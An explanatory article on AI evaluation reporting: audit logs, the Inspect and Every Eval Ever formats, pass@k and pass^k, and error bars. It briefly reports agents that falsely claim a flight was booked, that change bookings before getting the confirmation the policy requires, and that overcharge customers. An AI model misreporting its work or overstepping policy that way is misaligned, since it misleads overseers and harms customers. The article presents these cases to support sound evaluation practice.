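# Audit Logs and Summary Dashboards in AI Evaluation Reporting

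## What an evaluation produces and who reads it

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a set of problems, records what it does and applies a rule to decide how well it did. The evaluation is first-party if the system's developer runs it, and third-party if somebody independent does, such as a university or a government institute. Either kind normally produces a log, which is a machine-readable record of the settings and every step the system took. A log kept so that people can check the result is called an audit log. Most evaluations also produce a summary for readers who will not open the log, such as a table of scores, a chart or a paragraph in a report. A summary displayed on a screen is called a dashboard.

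People mostly base decisions on the summary. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe that scores on benchmarks (standard sets of problems used to compare systems) shape choices about release, funding and deployment. So it matters how a score is produced and what information is lost in the process.

### One attempt, from task to score

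TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra, tests how well an AI agent handles airline customer service. It has 50 tasks, each a problem with defined inputs and a test of success. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to help that customer while following a written company policy. In a hypothetical task, the customer wants to move a booking from 12 May to 13 May.

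A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a scaffold of prompts, tools and a control loop, which let it look up a booking, change it and continue until the task is finished. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, treats any evaluation of "an agent" as a test of the two together.

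The harness is the software that runs the evaluation. It hands the task to the agent, records each step, calls the grader and adds up the results. The term can be ambiguous because Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness".

An attempt is one try by one system at one task, also called a trial, run, rollout or sample. It is a loop in which the model writes a message or calls a tool, gets the result, and decides what to do next. Here the agent might look up the booking, read the fare rules, change the flight, write to the customer and stop. Kirgis and colleagues describe loops that run from a handful of calls to thousands of steps. A loop ends when the agent decides that it is done or hits a step limit, a timeout or a cap on cost. The transcript is the step-by-step record of the attempt's messages, tool calls and results.

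A grader, which may be code, another model or a person, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. For the airline tasks, the grader is code that compares the database after the agent's attempt with the database a reference solution would have produced. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for this check. In Anthropic's example, an agent can finish with "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists in the database.

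Each task's verdict is a 1 or a 0. With one attempt per task, the harness adds up the 50 verdicts, divides by 50 and reports the result as a percentage. The flight-change task counts for two percentage points, the same as every other task, regardless of what happened during it.

A score of 0 can have unexpected causes. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found attempts at the original airline tasks that were never graded because the agent had closed the conversation in a way that did not trigger grading, and the archive records these as zeros too.

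### The same result as a log entry and as a dashboard cell

Inspect is open-source evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, a page of its documentation, an Inspect log holds the status of the evaluation, its settings, the aggregate results, counts of the tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and every attempt with its input, output, target and score. The flight change might look like this in such a log, simplified and with invented values:

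| Part of the log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | success |
| Settings | model and version, scaffold, tools, limit of 30 steps |
| Task and attempt | task 17, attempt 1 |
| Input | customer's request; policy document, including "obtain confirmation before any change" |
| Transcript | 1. look up booking; 2. read fare rules; 3. change flight to 13 May; 4. ask customer to confirm; 5. close conversation |
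| Target | booking on 13 May, all else unchanged |
| Score | 1 |
| Usage | 21,400 tokens in, 1,900 tokens out |

The attempt scores 1 because the final database is correct, but the transcript shows that the agent changed the flight at step 3, before asking the customer at step 4, which the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues list real cases of this kind, in which web agents broke written rules about when to involve the user, and agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

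For the dashboard side there is a real example. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public dashboard hosted at Princeton University, has a page for *TAU-bench Airline*, and in March 2026 its top row contained the following:

| Rank | Scaffold | Model | Verified | Accuracy | Cost | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TAU-bench Tool Calling | o4-mini High (April 2025) | ✓ | 56.00% | $11.36 | 1 |

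A score of 56% on 50 tasks means the agent passed 28, at about 23 cents per attempt. The row does not identify which 28. The score's two decimal places add little, since one task changes the result of a single run by two percentage points. The page gives a range for agents with several runs, but this agent has only one. Liu later found that some rows on HAL count the same model call twice in their costs, and nothing in a row shows whether it does. The dashboard offers the transcripts as encrypted downloads, so a reader willing to decrypt them can inspect them.

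A leaderboard like this condenses a large amount of data. The paper that introduced it, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, reports 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. The dataset behind *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) has since reached 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, each reduced to a pass or a fail.

A log and its summary can also share a file. The header of an Inspect log contains the aggregate scores, and software can read the header without the rest of the file. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* describes a screen that opens on a summary of results and lets the user click through to individual messages and scoring decisions.

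### Evaluation logs and operation logs

In ordinary computing, "audit log" has another meaning, which is the record a live system keeps of who did what and when. An airline that deployed an agent to serve real customers would accumulate such a log, and its entries would look much like the ones above, with messages, tool calls, timestamps and errors. The word "log" alone does not distinguish the two. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, use it for any record that comes from using an AI system, whether in an evaluation or in a chatbot's conversations with users. Inspect's documentation also uses "audit trails" for corrections that people later make to an evaluation log.

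A reader can get a success rate from an evaluation log, but not from an operation log until somebody decides what success would have been in each case. In an evaluation, the evaluator chooses the tasks, fixes the test of success in advance and can run the whole thing again. In live operation, customers choose the tasks and nobody has written down the right answers. Anthropic lists the lack of "ground truth for grading" as a weakness of monitoring a live system, and lists showing how real users behave at scale as a strength. The success rate in an evaluation log, however, is for simulated customers with problems that the benchmark's designers thought up. "Audit log" can mean either kind of log, so a request to a vendor is ambiguous unless it specifies which.

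### The readers and their questions

People come to an evaluation with different questions, and one document rarely answers them all.

| Reader | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineer | Did the test work, and why did this attempt fail? | Transcripts, with the grader's input and verdict |
| Outside auditor | Does the published figure follow from the records? | The whole log and the grading code |
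| Regulator | Does the evidence support the safety claim, and how bad are the failures? | Failures by type and severity, with access to the records behind them |
| Executive | Is the system good enough to release or to fund? | A few figures, and any caveat that would change the decision |
| Buyer | Will it work on our cases, and at what price? | Results on tasks that resemble the buyer's own |
| Journalist | Is it really better than its rival, as the company claims? | Figures from comparable tests, and someone independent who has checked them |

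Engineers have the easiest access to transcripts and are the most likely to read them. Anthropic explains that when a task fails, the transcript shows whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. The company's rule is not to take scores at face value until someone has read some transcripts. Executives, buyers and journalists typically work from the final score, which doesn't show why a task failed.

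Sending everyone the log would not solve this, because logs are hard to read. An Inspect log can run to several gigabytes. Dubois and colleagues give the example of a cybersecurity test in which agents made 10 attempts at each of 40 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so the transcripts could have reached a billion tokens. They call reading every transcript in a large dataset impractical and recommend reading samples. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, uses a language model as its auditor because a model can get through more material per run than a human grader. A reader also has to know what instructions the agent was given, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that these are awkward to reconstruct because they come partly from the benchmark, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model's provider. They think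 log analysis (the systematic reading of transcripts to learn how outcomes came about) has not become standard practice because it takes time and money and skipping it has few consequences.

Unlike a log, a summary is easy to use but can't be checked on its own. Anyone can compare a score of 56.00% with another model's, put it on a slide, or base a decision on it, but the score alone doesn't show whether it is correct. Liu audited two carefully maintained public leaderboards and found four errors in the software that graded, priced, stored or re-scored attempts. Each error had produced a plausible number, and none was detectable from the score alone. Finding them required recomputing the figures from lower-level records and comparing the results.

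### The case for publishing every result

Complaints about reporting only aggregate results predate the current generation of agents. The best known is *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a 2023 article in *Science* by the psychologist Ryan Burnell and fifteen co-authors. It argued that aggregate figures hide when a system fails, and that researchers rarely publish the results on individual test items that would let anyone find out.

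A program that classified faces as male or female was 90% accurate overall, but a breakdown showed that it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The average also depends on which faces are in the test, so the same program would score far higher if it were tested only on light-skinned faces. An average also gives each part of a test a weight, even if nobody chose it. On the leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, understanding sports counted as much as causal reasoning.

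Burnell and colleagues supported their claim that item-level results were rare by citing a figure of 4% of papers at top AI venues. The figure comes from *State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018), which surveyed 400 papers, 325 of them empirical, from conferences held between 2013 and 2016. It is decent evidence that the field rarely reported item-level results then, but no evidence about how developers of today's language models report theirs. Whatever the current percentage, outsiders without item-level results must either take a score at face value or pay to run the test again, which keeps getting more expensive.

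The article made four proposals:

- Report performance broken down by the features of a problem that might affect it, and explain any averaging.
- Design benchmarks to vary those features systematically, and label each item accordingly.
- Publish every recorded result for each system on each item, including partial or full traces where they exist.
- Publish the test items themselves, with their labels.

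Burnell and colleagues acknowledged that labelling items takes labour, that small slices of data produce patterns by chance, and that privacy sometimes rules out release. They could point to HELM as evidence that their proposals were realistic, since the developers of this language-model benchmark had already published item-level results for a variety of models.

Press coverage explained what the argument means for people outside research. In VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, Burnell said that ChatGPT's 90th-percentile score on the bar exam is not enough to decide on legal use, because the questions it got wrong might be the most important or most common ones in practice. In Santa Fe Institute's *Rethinking how we report AI research*, his co-author Melanie Mitchell acknowledged that new publication habits have limited effect when industry does so much of the development, and raised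 the possibility of regulatory approval like that for medical products.

The third proposal turned out to be the most demanding for agents. A table with a 1 or 0 for each item would show which 28 airline tasks o4-mini passed, but a reader needs the trace to see whether the agent asked the customer before changing the flight. Shared log formats and public archives of transcripts, including HAL's, have appeared since 2023.

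## Recording each attempt

In 2023, Meta's language model LLaMA 65B received two very different scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. The model scored 63.7% with HELM, a harness from Stanford University, and 48.8% with the LM Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) attributes the gap to the difference between the two harnesses.

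Users noticed that the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, showed LLaMA scores far below those in Meta's own paper. According to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the leaderboard was a wrapper around EleutherAI's harness. A user in the forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* wrote that the leaderboard was running an old version of that harness, with a fault in how it cut text into tokens, and that a later version would score LLaMA 65B at 63.7. This is one user's claim, and the same post gives an average gain of only about five points for LLaMA models. But if it is right, a reader would have needed the harness's exact version, not just its name, to explain the gap.

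Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports scores from one standard set of prompts, breaks them down by subject and releases every raw prompt and prediction. A reader who doubts a score can look up individual questions and check the prompt the model received and the answer it gave.

An outsider has to be able to apply the same grading rule to the stored attempts and get the same score. The record can be short for a multiple-choice test, but it has to cover a lot more for an agent.

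### Inputs, execution and outputs

Kirgis and colleagues divide the record of an agent's attempt into inputs, execution and outputs.

Inputs are everything the agent has before it acts. They include the task's instructions and constraints, the scaffold's tools and stopping rules, and any system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation).

Execution is the loop of messages and tool calls that makes up the attempt. It can branch into sub-agents working in parallel, and it often includes the model's written reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues think this reasoning is especially important because an agent's intentions often appear there before they affect its actions.

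Outputs are the final submission and its grading, which people tend to forget. A log that ends with "score: 0" records the grader's decision but not what the grader looked at or what rule it applied. Kirgis and colleagues want all three in the log because grading is itself a source of error. A model acting as grader may judge the same answer differently on two occasions, a matching rule may be too strict, and the "right" answer may change after the run. For example, in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, an overly strict tolerance for numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. If the log has the submission and the rule, an evaluator can fix an error like this by re-grading the stored attempts with a corrected grader instead of paying for the whole run again.

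How much of the record a reader needs depends on the question. A reader checking the arithmetic needs only the verdicts and the rule for combining them. A reader looking for clever moves by the agent may need only the execution loop. But deciding whether the agent cheated also requires the full instructions, because a shortcut that is legitimate under some instructions can be forbidden under others.

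The invented record below shows an attempt at an airline task in which a customer asks to add two bags to a booking. For each field, the right-hand column gives the question that nobody could answer without it.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | run 7f3a, task 31, attempt 2 of 5 | Did the score count this attempt once, twice or never? |
| Model and access | model name with release date; provider's own service | Do two scores belong to the same model, served the same way? |
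| Code version | harness 2.1, commit 9c04e1, no local changes | Did the test software change between two runs? |
| Settings | temperature 0, limit of 30 steps | Would a second run be likely to differ? Was the limit too tight? |
| Instructions | customer's request; policy, including "gold members: two free bags"; list of tools | Did the agent break a rule or follow it? |
| Steps | 1. look up booking; 2. look up membership (gold); 3. ask customer to confirm; 4. add two free bags; 5. close conversation | How did the agent get there? |
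| Errors and retries | none | Did the agent fail, or did the connection? |
| Reason for stopping | agent closed the conversation | Did the agent finish, or did a limit cut it off? |
| Submission | booking with two bags, fee $0 | What was there to judge? |
| Grader's input and rule | final database; must equal reference, which has one free bag | Was the test of success correct? |
| Grader's decision | 0; "free bags: expected 1, found 2" | Which difference cost the point? |
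| Corrections | none | Is this the original score? |

A dashboard counts this attempt as a failure, but the record shows that the agent followed the policy and that the reference answer contradicts it. To see this, a reader needs the policy from the inputs, the fourth step from the execution and the reference answer from the outputs. The record should also label each step with who took it, so that readers don't mistake the grader's actions for the agent's.

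### The Inspect format

Inspect writes a log for every evaluation it runs, including those that crash. A log consists of a header, which describes the run as a whole, and a set of sample records. In Inspect's vocabulary a "sample" is a task with its input and target, and an "epoch" is one pass through all the tasks, so the record for sample 31, epoch 2 is the second attempt at task 31. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, a reference page for programmers, lists the fields. The main parts of the header are these:

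| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| `status`, `error` | whether the run is still marked as started, succeeded, was cancelled or hit an error |
| `eval` | task and version, dataset with sample IDs, model, settings and limits, graders, software versions, code commit |
| `plan` | the processing steps in the scaffold and their settings |
| `results` | attempts planned and completed; for each grader, attempts scored and unscored; the metrics |
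| `stats` | start and end times, tokens by model |
| `config_updates` | settings that somebody changed during the run |
| `log_updates` | edits to labels and metadata after the run |

Several of these fields exist because a simpler record would mislead readers. A code commit identifies the exact version of the evaluation's source code only if nobody had changed the files since, so Inspect adds a `dirty` flag for uncommitted changes. An operator can change a time limit during a run, so the log stores the launch value and each later change, along with who made it. `status: success` describes the run rather than the agent. When an operator recovers a crashed log, Inspect can mark the unfinished attempts as terminated and still finalize the log as a success, so the number of completed attempts is a better guide to what happened.

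A sample record holds the input, target, output and score, along with the conversation, any files and setup script, and the times. Other fields record problems with the attempt, such as an error, a retry, or a limit that stopped the agent. Another field records fallbacks, when a different model replaced the one under test. Without it, a score could include another model's work without anyone knowing.

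The score includes a value, the answer that the grader extracted from the output, an explanation and a history of edits. If a grader can't reach a verdict, it can store the score as "not a number" with a reason, and Inspect then leaves the attempt out of the average instead of counting it as a zero. A model used as a grader can also save the transcript of its grading. The format can therefore hold everything Kirgis and colleagues ask for, but whoever writes the grader decides whether to fill in the explanation.

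Each attempt's record includes a list of events alongside the conversation, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* describes each type. A model event holds one call to the model, with the messages it received, the tools available, the settings and the reply. A tool event holds the function's name, its arguments, the result and any error. Sandbox events record commands and file operations inside the sandbox, the closed-off environment where an agent can run code. Other events record approvals (someone allowed, changed or rejected a tool call), limits, errors and scores, including intermediate ones. In the flight-change example from the first section, a reader could see from the conversation that the agent changed the flight before asking. The events would also show the exact arguments of the call and whether the harness had retried it.

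Inspect can save all this as either .eval or .json. The default, .eval, is a compressed binary format that is typically an eighth the size of .json and lets software read one attempt without loading the others. A .json file is plain text that any program can read, but it opens slowly in Inspect's viewer if it is larger than about 50 megabytes.

The header alone is enough to compare settings across hundreds of runs or find runs with unscored attempts. Inspect can also load just the sample summaries, which contain each attempt's input, target, error status and score but leave out the conversation and the events. UK AISI says loading the summaries takes "orders of magnitude" less time than reading every sample. A reader can use the summaries to recompute the average given in the header, but needs the full record to check whether an individual attempt was scored correctly.

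The log also lets other people repeat the evaluation. A command in UK AISI's *inspect log* extracts the complete run configuration into a file, which they can feed back into Inspect.

People can edit an Inspect log after the run. If a grader had a bug, an evaluator can change a score, and Inspect keeps the old value, records who changed it and why, and recalculates the averages. The evaluator can also exclude an attempt from the metrics. Inspect then rewrites the file in place but keeps the earlier score in its history. This system is good for honest corrections but doesn't protect against dishonest ones, since whoever writes a log controls every field in it, as UK AISI warns.

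### Every Eval Ever, a common format

HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect store much the same information but name and arrange it differently. HELM, for example, spreads a single run over four or five files. Kirgis and colleagues think some variety is healthy for now, because it keeps the field from settling too early on a poor format, but they also want tools to read each other's logs. Every Eval Ever, from June 2026, attempts this with a common format for results from any source and a public repository on Hugging Face to hold them. It doesn't run evaluations itself. A related project, OpenEval, builds its repository around individual test items.

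Batzner and colleagues consulted about 150 researchers on the design. They organise the format into five blocks of metadata:

| Block | What it records |
|---|---|
| Source | who ran the evaluation, their relationship to the developer, and whether the result comes from a run or from a published page |
| Model | the model's identifier, and the hosted service or local software that ran it |
| Configuration | temperature (how much randomness goes into the output), length limits, stop sequences and similar settings |
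| Results | each score, with its metric, range, uncertainty and whether lower is better |
| Instance data | prompts, outputs, reference answers and scores for individual items |

The fifth block, instance data, is optional, so IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts four blocks and treats the fifth as an extra.

Readers need the metric block to interpret a score. A score of 0.31 is good on a measure of toxicity, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. Even scores with the same metric name can differ in how they were calculated. Software computes perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, as exp(L/N), where L is the model's total loss on the text and N is the text's length. Some programs count N in tokens and others in words. For Llama-2-7B, with the same L, counting tokens gives 5.47 and counting words gives 8.79. Both kinds of program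 call the result "perplexity", so a reader can't tell from the name that the two figures aren't comparable.

In practice a record is one or two files. The aggregate file is a JSON document with the first four blocks. An optional companion file has one line for each item, and for agents a line can include the whole sequence of messages and tool calls. Several identifiers connect them:

- `evaluation_id` appears in both files and ties each item to its run.
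- `evaluation_result_id` ties an item to one particular score, which matters when a run reports several.
- `sample_id` is the benchmark's own label for the item.
- `sample_hash` is a fingerprint computed from the text of the prompt and the reference answer.

The aggregate file also stores the companion's row count and a checksum, which changes if anyone alters the file.

A fingerprint can show that two items differ even when their labels match. Batzner and colleagues found such a case when they re-ran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared the results with HELM's official records, item by item. On one benchmark, which asks whether two product listings describe the same product, both sets of records had 1,000 items, and all the labels matched but none of the fingerprints did. A newer version of pandas, a data-processing library, had changed the order of the rows, so the same recipe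 with the same random seed picked different products, and anyone matching by label would have compared answers to different questions.

Another benchmark in the same study shows why the record needs settings as well as outputs. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the official and repeated scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. The recorded temperature was 1.0, so the models' answers were partly random. If an item scores 1 with probability p on each run, two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 92% when p is 0.04. Differences in difficulty between items push the agreement up a little. Disagreement on this scale is therefore not evidence of a fault. The stored outputs complicate this explanation, however, because the settings specify five answers per question and the official HELM file contains only one.

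#### Converters and corrections

Few people will retype old logs, so the project supplies converters for Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's harness, and volunteers have added more for public leaderboards. When the original log is incomplete, a converter has to fill in what is missing. If an Inspect log has no score for an item, the converter grades the item by comparing the output with the reference answer. If an item from EleutherAI's harness has no numeric score, the converter records 0.0 and marks the answer as incorrect. Readers can't tell a missing score from a wrong answer in the converted log, so auditors should prefer the original wherever it survives.

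The repository's rule for mistakes is stricter than Inspect's. Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody may change it, because other people's analyses may already depend on it. To correct a typo, a contributor submits a new record, and the fields `superseded_by` and `preceded_by` link the two. A record based on faulty data stays in the repository with a retraction flag and a short reason. If two parties dispute a result and neither is clearly wrong, the maintainers label the dispute and keep both versions. These rules are still a proposal, and Batzner and colleagues say they have had no disputes so far.

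Both LLaMA scores would be valid records under these rules. Each would name its harness, so a reader comparing them would see the reason for the gap without a blog post to explain it.

### Complete or partial records

The log format in Every Eval Ever accepts partial records. It requires seven top-level fields, but details within those fields can be missing or marked as unknown. For example, the record's creation time is compulsory, but the time of the evaluation is optional.

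Records should be complete because missing details are hard to recover later and tend to be the ones that matter. Kirgis and colleagues make it a principle that evaluators should check that a record has its essential parts before analysing it. They add that the lack of such basics often blocks log analysis in practice. Optional fields also tend to stay empty. In Every Eval Ever, for example, the service that ran the model is missing or unknown in 98% of rows.

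Every Eval Ever accepts partial records because a strict format would exclude most of what exists. About 71% of the runs in the repository come from alphaXiv, a website built around academic papers, and papers seldom give all the settings. Batzner and colleagues expect laboratories to go on omitting settings for proprietary systems, so requiring complete records would probably disproportionately exclude the commercial models that most people use. Compulsory fields can also encourage guessing. A contributor who doesn't know the temperature may enter the default, and a wrong value is worse than a blank. Every Eval Ever therefore leaves unknown settings out and marks them as absent.

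Batzner and colleagues illustrate the policy with a hypothetical third MMLU score for LLaMA 65B, from someone who doesn't say which harness produced it. The repository accepts the record with a warning. A researcher comparing harnesses can filter the record out, and one counting how often people test the model can keep it.

These arguments mostly apply at different times. An archive of old results has to accept incomplete records, because nobody can go back and record the temperature of a run from 2023. Someone running an evaluation today can record such details easily, since a harness like Inspect fills in most fields automatically and storing them costs very little compared with running the models. A sensible rule is to require complete records for new runs and accept incomplete ones for old runs, with every gap visible.

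### What a log cannot hold

Even a complete log records only what the harness sends and receives. Much of each attempt takes place on the model provider's computers, and the log does not capture that part.

The provider may add its own system prompt, which the log can't contain unless the provider discloses it, and may also change the software that serves the model. Batzner and colleagues found a case that shows how hard such differences are to diagnose afterwards. In HELM's official records for the model Pythia-6.9B, every answer to one reasoning benchmark was empty and scored zero. The repeat run, with the same prompts, produced real answers, some of them correct. The original files showed that the model had written something each time but had begun with a line break. The settings treated the line break as a signal to stop, so HELM trimmed the answer to nothing. The two runs had probably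 used different services, but the official record didn't name the service, so the researchers had to work it out from HELM's source code and run files.

Inspect reduces this problem a little. By default, it saves the raw request and response for the first few calls to each model and for every call that fails, and an evaluator can choose to save them all. For several large providers, it also stores the provider's ID for each request. An evaluator with a puzzling result can then ask the provider about that request, though the answer depends on what the provider has kept and is willing to share.

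A log may also lack the model's reasoning, because a harness can store reasoning only if the provider sends it, and some providers send only a summary or nothing. Every Eval Ever has a field for the number of tokens a model used for reasoning, so a record may show that the model reasoned at length without including any of the reasoning. This hardly matters for checking a score, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule, because intentions often appear first in the reasoning.

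Some events inside the evaluator's own system still go unrecorded. Inspect cuts the input and output of sandbox commands to 100 lines in its sandbox events, so a password on line 140 of a file wouldn't appear there. Bugs can also leave gaps. UK AISI's changelog for Inspect lists fixes for bugs that dropped some sandbox events, skipped some samples when software read a log back, and let an agent's commands bypass the transcript. The absence of an action from a transcript is therefore weaker evidence than its presence, particularly in older logs.

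### Storage and retention

Agent logs are large partly because they repeat messages. A language model has no memory between calls, so the scaffold sends it the whole conversation every time. If each step adds one message and the log saves the full input of every call, the log of an N-step attempt contains N(N + 1)/2 messages. That is 465 messages for 30 steps and 500,500 for 1,000 steps. Newer versions of Inspect store each repeated message once and use better compression. UK AISI reports that files for typical agent benchmarks shrink to about a tenth of their former size, with larger savings on longer tasks.

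An evaluator can also save space by leaving things out of the log, but some omissions can't be undone. Inspect can restore repeated messages later. If the evaluator turns off image logging, however, the images are never saved in the log, so reviewers can't use it to check what an agent saw on a screen.

Rerunning an evaluation is usually a poor substitute for keeping the log. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the runs in their repository would cost about $221,000 at the prices of a mid-range model, with a second model as grader. They assume short questions and answers and leave out the extra expense of agents, which would make the total far higher. Rerunning also produces new attempts, which can't show what happened in the old ones, and it is impossible once a provider withdraws the model.

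There is little guidance on how long to keep logs. Inspect's documentation gives no retention period. By default, the software writes logs to a folder on the machine that ran the evaluation, so the evidence for a published score may last only as long as that machine. UK AISI describes Amazon's cloud storage as more permanent and secure. Every Eval Ever intends to keep even retracted records so that earlier analyses can be reproduced. For everyone else, a reasonable minimum is to keep the full log for as long as anyone relies on the score.

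## Turning attempts into summary figures

Once the attempts have verdicts, the harness holds them in a grid with a row for each task and a column for each run (one pass through all the tasks). Software then condenses the grid into the few figures that appear in a report. An invented example shows what information this loses.

Two systems each make five attempts at the same ten tasks. System A solves six of the tasks every time and never solves the other four. System B solves each task in three of its five attempts.

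| What remains | System A | System B | What this step discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 verdicts | 30 passes, 20 failures | 30 passes, 20 failures | how each attempt went |
| 10 totals, one per task | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | which runs succeeded |
| 1 average | 60% | 60% | which tasks succeeded, and how consistently |

Both systems score 60%, but a company should use them differently. It could give System A the six tasks that System A always solves and leave the other four to its staff. System B solves no task every time, but when it fails, a second try will often succeed.

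### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two figures tell these systems apart. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The other, pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Both are averages over the tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gave the usual way to estimate pass@k, and *τ-bench* (2024), the paper behind the airline benchmark, proposed pass^k. If a task has n recorded attempts and c of them succeeded, the estimates are:

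- pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The formulas assume that k of the n recorded attempts are picked at random. For one of System B's tasks and k = 2, there are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs of attempts. One pair has two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. Three pairs have two successes, so pass^2 is 3/10, or 30%.

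| Figure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average (pass@1) | 60% | 60% |
| pass@2 | 60% | 90% |
| pass^2 | 60% | 30% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 100% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 0% |

Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the share of tasks on which five attempts include both successes and failures. That share is 0% for System A and 100% for System B.

A reader can't work out either figure from the average. Putting 60% into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 99% for both systems. That is far too high for System A, whose failures all fall on the same four tasks, where retrying doesn't help. This shortcut is biased even for a single task, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* warns that it consistently gives too low a result. If System B's true success rate on a task is 60%, its true pass@2 is 84%. Over many sets of five attempts, the shortcut's estimates would average about 79%, while those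 from the formula in the list above would average 84%.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one sample. When k equals n, each task contributes either 0 or 1. System B's pass^5 is 0% because it happened to fail every task exactly twice, but a system with a true success rate of 60% on every task would succeed five times in a row on about 8% of them. It is therefore better to record more than k attempts at each task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) reported pass@5 and pass^5 from ten attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for agents to fix.

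Real systems fall between A and B. The table below adds two results from *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use that gives no partial credit.

| Model and benchmark | k | Average | pass@k | pass^k | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |
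| Kimi-K3, E-Bench | 3 | 73.8% | 87.6% | 58.8% | 28.8% |
| GPT-5.5, E-Bench | 3 | over 66% | 83.0% | 57.6% | 25.4% |

Given three attempts at each task, even the strongest model on E-Bench would both succeed and fail at least once on more than a quarter of the tasks. Its developer could truthfully advertise a score of 88%, 74% or 59%, depending on how it summarized the attempts.

The right figure depends on the job. *τ-bench* associates pass@k with work such as programming, where unit tests can pick out a working solution from several attempts, and proposes pass^k for work such as customer service, where consistency matters. An airline customer, for example, can't choose the best of five conversations. A report should state k with either figure, since more attempts can only raise pass@k and lower pass^k.

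### How uncertain the average is

An average from ten tasks is only a rough guide to how a system would do on other tasks of the same kind. The standard error measures roughly how far such an average tends to fall from the true value. For System A, the obvious calculation treats the 50 attempts as 50 independent results:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.07

This is wrong, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains, because several answers to the same question aren't independent. The correct method first averages the attempts at each task and then computes the standard error from those averages. System A has six task averages of 1 and four of 0, with a variance of about 0.267, so the standard error is:

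√(0.267 / 10) ≈ 0.16

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. It runs from 46% to 74% with the wrong calculation and from 28% to 92% with the right one. The difference is so large because System A's four later attempts at a task always repeat the result of the first, so the 50 attempts contain no more information about its ability than ten would.

Miller's analysis also shows when extra attempts are worth paying for. With N tasks and K attempts at each, the variance of the average is:

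(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / K) / N

Raising K, the number of attempts per task, does not reduce System A's standard error, because all of its variance is between tasks. System B's variance is all within tasks, so its standard error falls from about 0.15 with one attempt per task to 0.07 with five. Adding tasks reduces the standard error for both systems. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, making two attempts per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, making four cuts it by half, and no number of attempts could cut it by more than two thirds.

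Related tasks cause the same problem as repeated attempts. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points on DROP when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he grouped them by passage. For MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, the two figures were 0.86 and 1.62.

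All of this assumes the reader wants to know about tasks beyond the ten in the test. If the reader cares only about those ten, System A's 60% is effectively exact, because it never varied. Most people who read a benchmark score want to generalise from it, so the larger standard error is usually the relevant one.

Ten tasks are also too few for this formula to be reliable. System B's task averages are all 0.6, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though 50 attempts can't establish B's ability exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals like this one, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. One of its examples is a tool-use test with only 20 questions. A report on such a small test should state the number of tasks prominently, whatever interval it uses.

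### Choosing the best run

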